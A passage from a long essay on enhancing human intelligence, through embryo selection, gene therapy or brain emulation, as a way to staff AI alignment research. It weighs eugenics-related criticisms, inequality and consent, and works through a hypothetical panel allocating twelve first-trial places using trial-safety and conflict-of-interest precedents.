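The first claim, about the idea's origins, proves the least. Galton also introduced correlation, and that is no reason for statisticians to stop using it. An idea's origins can still show which mistakes to look for, and eugenicists made two that could easily recur. They were far too confident that they could measure inborn ability, and they assumed that people who had it should make decisions for people who didn't.

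Some writers on the left also object to how Gebru and Torres tell the history. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh called their account a conspiracy theory, and discussed it again on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They agree with some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elites, but argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. "Conspiracy theory" seems too strong, because the overlaps in people, money and ideas are real and mostly public.

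Ozy Brennan's more precise objection, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, is that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to enhance anybody. Brennan still finds the label useful for premises that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that there is nothing unique about human minds. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, who would look very alike to a medieval peasant.

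### Ranking people by intelligence

Choosing people by ability isn't objectionable in itself; hospitals do it when they hire surgeons. It becomes objectionable when people treat a ranking for one job as a ranking of human worth. Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, told Mother Jones that the idea of genetically optimising IQ reinforces the false belief that some people are "more worthwhile" than others. The Harvard geneticist Sasha Gusev thinks many people in Silicon Valley already believe they owe their success to "good genes" and now see a way to pass the advantage on.

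Some people in the embryo business have said things that justify the concern. Jonathan Anomaly, who handles communications for the screening company Herasight, published a paper in 2018 called "Defending Eugenics". He worried that successful, educated women were "substituting cats for kids", with bad effects on the gene pool. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates, said on his podcast in 2024 that "the dumb ones" would make up more and more of the population and get in the way of the geniuses. He and his wife Simone invested early in Bootstrap Bio, a start-up that has since closed for lack of money. Its founders argued that very few people are clever enough to protect the world from AGI.

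None of this shows that Benson-Tilsen or Yudkowsky agrees with Collins, and it would be unfair to condemn a plan for its worst supporters. But a plan that depends on rare geniuses will attract people who think geniuses matter more than everyone else. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who had earlier defended a liberal form of eugenics, warned in 2013 against creating beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people. The members of an enhanced research team could gain that status in practice if everyone regarded them as irreplaceable.

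Present genetic scores are also a poor basis for ranking anyone. According to Merchant, the latest score for educational attainment accounts for about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. The drop for siblings matters most, because embryos from one couple are siblings. Among strangers, the score partly reflects which families had money and good schools, and that can't help a couple choose between embryos that would have the same parents and home. A safety programme that relied on these scores to produce future researchers would select poorly, and mainly among children of European ancestry.

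Techniques for adults would avoid that problem if the committee judged people by their work. It would still have to resist treating the people it turned down as less valuable. One practical test is whether the committee would enhance a superb negotiator with an ordinary IQ if the world most needed a treaty.

### Who gets the benefit

Embryo screening already costs more than most families can spend. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, reports that Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of an IVF cycle that starts at around $15,000. A couple with five embryos would pay at least $27,500. Nucleus sells a plan that combines screening and IVF for about $40,000. Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely told the Wall Street Journal that the feared outcome, in which the rich turn themselves into a genetic caste and "the rest of us are proles", is a good science fiction plot.

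For now, buyers probably aren't getting much of an advantage. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's ethics and practice committees concluded that this kind of screening was unproven and shouldn't be in clinical use. Nucleus maintains that peer-reviewed research supports its tests. Merchant fears a genetic divide less than the effects of believing in one. Parents who think success is mainly genetic might spend their money on their own children's DNA and lose interest in paying for everyone's schools.

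Supporters can't dismiss the inequality by pointing out how weak the tests are, because the plan needs a technique strong enough to produce people who could solve alignment. Such a technique would also be strong enough to create a caste, so who can afford it would matter much more.

Collins replies that he expects a genetically enhanced society to be much less equal but better for the poor, just as the poorest Americans now have phones and refrigerators. Prices for new technology do often fall. The first human genome cost $3 billion to decode, and by 2019 a laboratory could do it for about $1,000. But cheap sequencing hasn't made IVF cheap, which still takes doctors, drugs and minor surgery. And unlike the first owners of mobile phones, people with a large lead in intelligence might be able to use it to keep others from getting the same technology, through patents, money or political influence.

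If the first recipients were adult volunteers from safety research, the advantage would go to people with the right jobs and connections, few of whom are billionaires. A researchers-first rule might keep the very rich from buying the first places. But whoever owned the technique would still have a good deal of power over the recipients, who would depend on the owner for check-ups and repairs.

### Free choice and its limits

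Defenders of enhancement usually reply that eugenics was wrong because governments forced it on people. Agar set out an alternative in the late 1990s under the name "liberal eugenics". The state would stay neutral about what makes a good life and let parents decide which techniques, if any, to use, whereas the old eugenicists wanted to fit everyone to a single design.

The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu went further in 2001 and argued that parents who can choose between embryos have an obligation to pick the one with the best expected life. He meant a moral obligation, which others may urge on parents but the law shouldn't enforce. Disability rights campaigners objected that the principle implies disabled people's lives are worth less. Savulescu's supporters answer that people can prefer to avoid a disability and still value those who have it. They argue that a pregnant woman who takes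 folic acid to prevent spina bifida doesn't insult anyone with the condition.

In *Should Parents Genetically Engineer Their Children?* (2026), the philosopher Veit defends designer babies on similar grounds. He thinks it is uncharitable to group today's supporters with the Nazis, because the supporters mainly want to improve individual lives. He adds that parents already try to give their children every advantage, and that critics of "helicopter parents" mostly object to things that don't help the child. Savulescu, Sandberg and Guy Kahane similarly define enhancement as a change that improves a person's chances of leading a good life.

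These replies answer the comparison with forced sterilisation, but they fit the AI safety plan less well because its stated purpose is to save everyone else. Huxley's reason for improving people was the good of the whole species, and Agar and Savulescu built their defence on a different one. Adults can choose to take risks for the public good, as firefighters do, so free choice remains a strong defence of using adult volunteers, but nobody can make that choice for an embryo.

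Benson-Tilsen's version largely avoids the difficulty because no child would have an assigned purpose. He wants parents in general to have these techniques and hopes that some of the children will later work on AI. The difficulty would return if a fund recruited parents specifically to produce alignment researchers. It would be worse if a government did so, since the government would no longer be neutral in Agar's sense. Children born under either scheme would grow up knowing that many adults expected them to save the world, and they might well prefer to do something else, such as music.

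Free choices can also add up to pressure. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says that a liberal eugenics programme would be very illiberal in practice. Denmark began offering prenatal screening to all pregnant women in 2004. Although nobody is compelled, nearly all who learn that the fetus has Down syndrome end the pregnancy, and in 2019 only 18 children with the condition were born there. Each decision may have been right for that family, but together they change what a parent who decides otherwise can expect from doctors, schools and neighbours.

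The same could happen with intelligence. Some of the most sought-after preschools in Silicon Valley already require IQ tests. If most of the other applicants' parents had selected for a high score, a couple who refused would put their child at a disadvantage and might feel they had no real choice. While the gains from selection are small, defenders can reasonably reply that tutoring creates similar pressure and nobody proposes to ban it. If the gains became large, a government that wanted to keep the choice free would have to protect people who refused, for example by barring schools and insurers from asking for genetic scores.

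Pressure on adult volunteers could be more direct because the field is so small. An alignment researcher whose ten closest colleagues had all had their genes edited would struggle to keep up with them, and might agree to editing just to keep a job. Emulation could bring back selection in a more extreme form. An operator who kept only the best copies, as Shulman imagined, would control who existed in the next generation much more closely than any eugenicist ever did.

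### Whose catastrophe counts

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which describes the dispute between people who work on AI ethics and people who work on alignment, reports another form of the elitism charge. On this view, rich and powerful people focus on extinction because it is almost the only harm from AI that would affect them, while discrimination and surveillance mostly hurt others. Their wealth and power may explain why some people find extinction interesting, but extinction is no less likely as a result, and it would kill poor people too.

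There is some evidence that safety researchers seldom study race. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject. The method exaggerates this gap, because each paper could go in only one category and the definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper about a racist algorithm would normally count as ethics, even if a safety researcher wrote it. But even among the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

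If safety researchers went first, the added brainpower would go to the subjects they already study and not to other people's problems, at least initially. The public might accept that to help prevent extinction, but hardly anyone has asked them. A 2021 report in the New England Journal of Medicine called for an urgent "society-wide conversation" about embryo selection. Congress has barred federal money for research on editing embryos to express public caution, but the ban has reduced the public's influence, because private investors largely decide where that research goes.

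Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, says that only prospective parents can make these choices. That is a fair answer when a couple wants to avoid a disease, but a poor one when the purpose is to change humanity's future. Benson-Tilsen at least argues for his plan in public.

### The case for wide access

Benson-Tilsen also gives one of the best arguments against letting a small group go first, though he doesn't apply it to safety researchers. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he observes that most people don't want anyone to build AGI, but a few are trying anyway. Societies usually regulate such minorities. But if only a few people have a technology that makes them more capable, a minority that already rejects society's rules may get it and use it to escape regulation. Or the people who have it may start out decent and later stop following the rules because nobody can make them.

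Wide access, by contrast, also strengthens the majority that does the regulating. He calls this "empowerment that democratizes" and writes that enhancement would provide it "IF" it were widely available (his capitals).

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the danger depends on how capable the minority is compared with everyone else. Suppose one person in a million would secretly build a dangerous AI if they could, and that doing so takes a fixed level of ability. Enhancing everyone equally would leave the minority no stronger relative to the majority, but more of its members would reach that level. Benson-Tilsen accepts that some enhanced people would work on AGI, but he argues that extra intelligence should do more for people trying to help, because doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only someone who knows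 where to cut and what to do next can help. That is plausible for surgery, but it is less reassuring if a single success by those doing harm is fatal.

Someone worried by this might prefer to enhance only people committed to safety, but such narrow access would bring back both of Benson-Tilsen's dangers. Anthropic's critics already think that the company, which was founded to be careful, no longer is. If Benson-Tilsen's argument is sound, one group should have the technique first only when everyone else can have it soon afterwards.

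How soon everyone else would need access depends on the technique. If safety researchers received a gene therapy that made them modestly cleverer two years before anyone else, they would have a two-year head start. If they were emulations running at 100 times human speed, they would gain 200 years of experience in that time, and giving everyone access might no longer remove their advantage.

Wider access also needs money and a definite plan. When Mother Jones asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop billionaire investors from taking control of the technology, he admitted that he had no great answer. Governments could help fund access, as Israel does by paying for IVF and genetic testing for up to two births per family, largely to prevent Tay-Sachs disease. An adult gene therapy program could set aside money for other people's doses and, before treating the first researcher, set a date when researchers'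 priority would end. A factory that can make the therapy for ten people can probably expand to make it for thousands.

No emulation project could honestly promise the public a turn until someone invents a far faster way to scan brains. On davidad's figures, 300 synchrotron beamlines would take ten years to scan one brain, and so a thousand years to scan a hundred.

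## A worked decision: twelve places in a first trial

Even under a plan for wide access, someone still has to choose who goes first. Nobody has yet had to make that choice for a strong enhancement technique, so the following case is hypothetical.

A single infusion appears to improve adults' reasoning modestly and permanently. The company that makes it has treated 100 people with Alzheimer's disease. Two of them suffered serious, lasting harm, so the company estimates the risk at 2%. The company can treat twelve healthy people in the first year. An AI safety institute paid $10 million of the trial's $40 million cost and wants all twelve places for its own researchers. A panel has the legal authority to decide who goes first.

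The institute has a reasonable case, since the trial might not exist without its money and its staff are willing to take the risk. But the immediate benefit would be small. If the infusion made each researcher 20% more productive, which is optimistic, the twelve would add the work of 2.4 people. That is about 0.2% of a safety field of 1,100, and the institute could get more by hiring three researchers. If the infusion worked and the whole field later took it, the gain would equal 220 extra researchers. The panel should therefore care most about how much everyone else would learn from the trial.

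### Seven questions, with the names last

| Order | The panel asks | Answer that stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which panel members could gain from the decision? | Too few members without a conflict remain |
| 2 | Why test healthy people now? | Treating more patients would teach nearly as much |
| 3 | How large could the risk be? | The highest plausible risk is above a limit the panel set beforehand |
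| 4 | How far apart will doctors treat people, and when will they stop? | The company has no fixed interval or no stopping rule |
| 5 | Who will measure the results? | Only the recipients, the institute or the company |
| 6 | What are the selection criteria? | They fail the tests for self-dealing |
| 7 | Who are the candidates, and do they freely accept the risk? | A candidate can't explain the risk or fears for their job (this rules out only that candidate) |

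The panel would publish its answers to the first six questions before it saw any names.

### Who has to leave the room

Public research funders already have detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Under the *Declaration of interests* policy of UKRI, Britain's main public funder, reviewers have a conflict if they work at the applicant's organisation or stand to gain professionally from the result. The appearance of a conflict also counts. Panel members with a conflict may have to leave the room, and the secretary should record when they go. *Peer reviews*, from the Science and Technology Facilities Council, one of UKRI's research councils, makes withdrawal automatic for anyone who works for the applicant's organisation.

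Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) generally can't judge an application from anyone they have worked or published with in the previous three years (*Advance Notice*, 2012). They must declare any conflicts before the review meeting and certify afterwards that they took no part in decisions where they had one.

A panel member who wants one of the twelve places benefits whenever a rival loses, so leaving the room only for their own application isn't enough. Wellcome's *Conflicts of interest policy* bars committee members who are applying to the same scheme from the whole meeting and from seeing any of the papers. A US Public Health Service regulation requires another group to review a panel member's application, because a panel that meets regularly might not be objective about one of its own members. For research contracts, NIH (2014) sends all the competing proposals to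 another panel if a member has a major role in one of them.

These rules would exclude many people who understand alignment, because the field is small and its members often coauthor papers. The American regulation allows waivers when there is no other practical way to get expert advice, provided the conflict is unlikely to affect that advice. A better solution would be to have conflicted researchers answer technical questions in writing before anyone applies, and to give them no vote.

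### Six men in London

The rules for spacing out treatments owe a great deal to a drug trial that went badly wrong on 13 March 2006. At a private unit on the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital, doctors gave eight healthy men infusions ten minutes apart. Six received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, and two received salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusions, by which time nearly everyone had received the drug. Within 16 hours all six men were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*, a later article on antibody design.

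Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times larger, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The regulator's medical assessor did not question the short gap between infusions. The ethics committee had asked for an immunologist's opinion and received three responses. Only one directly addressed the trial's design. It was on the drug company's notepaper and described the risk of this kind of reaction as low.

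An expert group led by Gordon Duff then recommended that researchers testing such drugs give the first dose to only one person and wait long enough for any reaction to appear before treating anyone else (CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). European regulators issued a guideline in 2007 and revised it after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016 (*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*).

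The current version is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). It calls for doctors to start each group with one person on the drug, or with one on the drug and one on placebo, and to review the results before treating the rest. In healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but less dangerous ones in the same group. A company may allow for longer reviews in its plan, but shortening one always requires a formal amendment. The guideline doesn't formally cover gene therapies, though it notes that some of its principles may apply to them.

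The panel could ask for twelve pairs, each with one person on the infusion and one on placebo. With four weeks between pairs, the last would start after 44 weeks, so the trial would still fit into the year. Four weeks is long enough to notice a severe immune reaction but not a slow-growing tumour, so the doctors would have to follow everyone for years.

### What a 2% risk could mean

With only 100 patients treated, the true risk of serious harm could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The chance that at least one of twelve people would be seriously harmed is about 22% if the risk is 2% (1 − 0.98¹²), and 58% if it is 7%.

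The Royal Statistical Society suggests judging a trial by the number of serious harms it is likely to cause, which here is 12 × 0.02, or 0.24. If the panel looked only at the average risk per participant, the company could recruit twelve more people, give them a placebo, and halve that average without protecting anyone.

The same 2% risk can also arise in two very different ways. Each healthy person might independently face a 2% risk, or there might be a 97.5% chance that the infusion is harmless to healthy people and a 2.5% chance that it injures 80% of them. The first volunteer's risk is the same either way, but treating people one at a time helps much more in the second case.

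| | Average number harmed if doctors treat all twelve at once | Average number harmed if they treat one at a time and stop at the first serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% risk | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 2.5% chance that it injures 80% of people | 0.24 | 0.025 |

These figures assume that any harm appears before the next person's turn. Spacing people out then prevents about nine-tenths of the expected injuries if the danger is all or nothing, but only about a tenth if the risk is steady. So the company couldn't answer worries about a steady 2% risk by promising to go slowly.

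There is no agreed limit on the risk to healthy volunteers. The Royal Statistical Society called for a public debate but didn't propose a figure. It did say that healthy volunteers shouldn't be used when the risk is high, and it counted any first-of-its-kind treatment as high-risk. The infusion has already been given to patients. If the company treated 200 more without another serious harm, the highest plausible risk would fall from 7% to about 2.4%. A panel that had set its limit at 3% would tell the company to treat those patients first.

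### Choosing people for the risk, not the job

The closest precedent for exposing healthy people to danger for everyone's benefit is the human challenge study, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. *Ethics review of covid 19* (Williams, 2022) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) published criteria for Covid challenge studies in May 2020. *Response to comment about article 'changes in memory and cognition'* (Chiu and Hampshire, 2025) confirms that these criteria guided the design of the first such study.

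*Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies*, by Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues, lists eight criteria, all of which a study must meet. A study needs a strong scientific reason and benefits that outweigh the risks. The researchers must consult the public, coordinate with other research and use an experienced site. They must also choose participants who face the least danger, have the study reviewed by an independent specialist committee, and make sure that volunteers understand what they are agreeing to.

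At the time, about 1% of infected people aged 18 to 30 needed hospital treatment and about 0.03% died. A 2% risk of lasting harm is worse than a 1% risk of needing hospital treatment, since most hospital patients recover. A Covid study could also have helped end a pandemic within months, whereas the infusion would at best make a few researchers somewhat more productive.

Under the WHO criteria, participants are chosen by how safely they can take part, but the institute wants to choose them by their job. Jamrozik and colleagues considered researchers who volunteer for their own kind of study. These researchers understand the risks unusually well, but they may feel pressure to take part, and other volunteers may be just as able to consent. Jamrozik and colleagues also advise against recruiting essential workers if losing them would seriously weaken the emergency response, which counts against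 the institute's plan if its researchers are hard to replace.

A doctor with no connection to the institute should explain the risks to each applicant, including the possible 7%, and test whether the applicant has understood them. The Royal Statistical Society wants volunteers to know everything about a trial's design except who is getting the placebo. As far as it could tell, nobody explicitly told the men in London that only two of the eight would get a placebo. The panel could also report refusals to the institute as "not selected", so that nobody's boss would know who had refused.

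Outsiders should judge the results too. With twelve people on the infusion and twelve on placebo, a real gain of seven or eight IQ points would be statistically significant only about a fifth of the time. Careful testing beforehand might raise that to half. When the evidence is this weak, judges who hope for a gain can easily find one, so the people scoring the tests shouldn't know who received the infusion. Colleagues from a single institute would probably compare notes and guess.

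### Four ways to fill the places

The panel could give the institute all twelve places, or hold an open call for alignment researchers and let outsiders judge the applications. It could also give six places to safety researchers from any organisation and six to people from other fields and countries. Or it could treat no healthy people until it knew more about the risk. The scores below are judgements on a scale from 0 to 5.

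| Allocation | Research benefit | Independence | Breadth | Reversibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the institute | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Open call judged by outsiders | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Mixed group | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| None yet | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

The open call scores highest on research benefit because the panel could pick the best people from both the institute and elsewhere. A mixed group would do a little less alignment work but would show whether the infusion helps different kinds of thinkers. Nobody can undo the infusion, so reversibility here means how easily the panel could correct a bad choice the following year. The institute scores lower on reversibility because it would expect the next twelve places as well. Waiting scores in the middle on breadth because it gives no group a head start but also includes no one.

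Adding up the scores treats all four qualities as equally important. If research benefit counts one to two times as much as each of the others, the mixed group ranks first. If it counts more than that, the open call ranks first, and if it counts less, waiting does. The institute's request can't rank first at any weighting, because the mixed group matches it on research benefit and scores higher on everything else.

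In this case the panel should wait, as long as the company can find more patients to treat. A year's delay would lose the extra work of 2.4 people in the short run. If the whole field would otherwise have received the infusion a year earlier, the loss could be up to 220 person-years, but only if the infusion works. Treating more patients would help to show whether it does. If there were no more patients to treat and the panel could accept the remaining risk, it should choose the mixed group.

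The institute might reply that nobody will pay for trials on these terms. That could be true, and it's a good reason to settle the terms before anyone pays $10 million. The company could offer the institute a share of future income or a refund, but not places in the trial.

### If the places were for emulation

Suppose instead that the twelve places were for brain scans, and that the operator could copy each emulation.

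| Allocation | Research benefit | Independence | Breadth | Reversibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the institute | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Open call judged by outsiders | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixed group | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| None yet | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

Waiting now ranks first outright. The mixed group matches the open call on research benefit, because fast emulations from other fields could learn alignment in weeks and their copies would make different mistakes. But reversibility scores fall sharply, since the scan kills the volunteer and the copies could soon outnumber the people meant to supervise them. The mixed group keeps one point because people from different backgrounds might watch one another.

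If people were emulated one at a time, the operator could also fill the remaining eleven places with copies of the first success, and would be strongly tempted to if each new scan took years. The panel would have to forbid copying until it had emulations of several people from different groups, and until the limits on a powerful group were in place.

Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive during the delay would disagree with giving waiting a 5 for reversibility, because waiting too long can't be undone either. If that score fell to 2, waiting would total 11 and the mixed group would narrowly win. But a points system lets a large benefit make up for a mistake that nobody could correct. For emulation with copying, it would be safer to require a minimum score for reversibility before adding up the scores.

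### Signs that the process has failed

The panel should publish a list of warning signs at the start, so that outsiders know what to look for:

- The selection criteria change after someone has seen the names. New safety data can justify a change, but it should apply to every candidate and come from people who haven't seen the list.
- Only the recipients, their colleagues or the company judge whether the infusion worked.
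- Everyone at the institute volunteers. If 40 people work there and all 40 accept a 2% risk of lasting harm, some of them probably felt they had no choice.
- The gap between treatments shrinks from four weeks to two because the trial is behind schedule.
- A volunteer becomes seriously ill, and the company's own doctors decide that the infusion had nothing to do with it. Under the European rule, a possible link is enough to stop.
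- Most of the panel's voting members need waivers.
- The company makes more than twelve doses and can't account for the rest.
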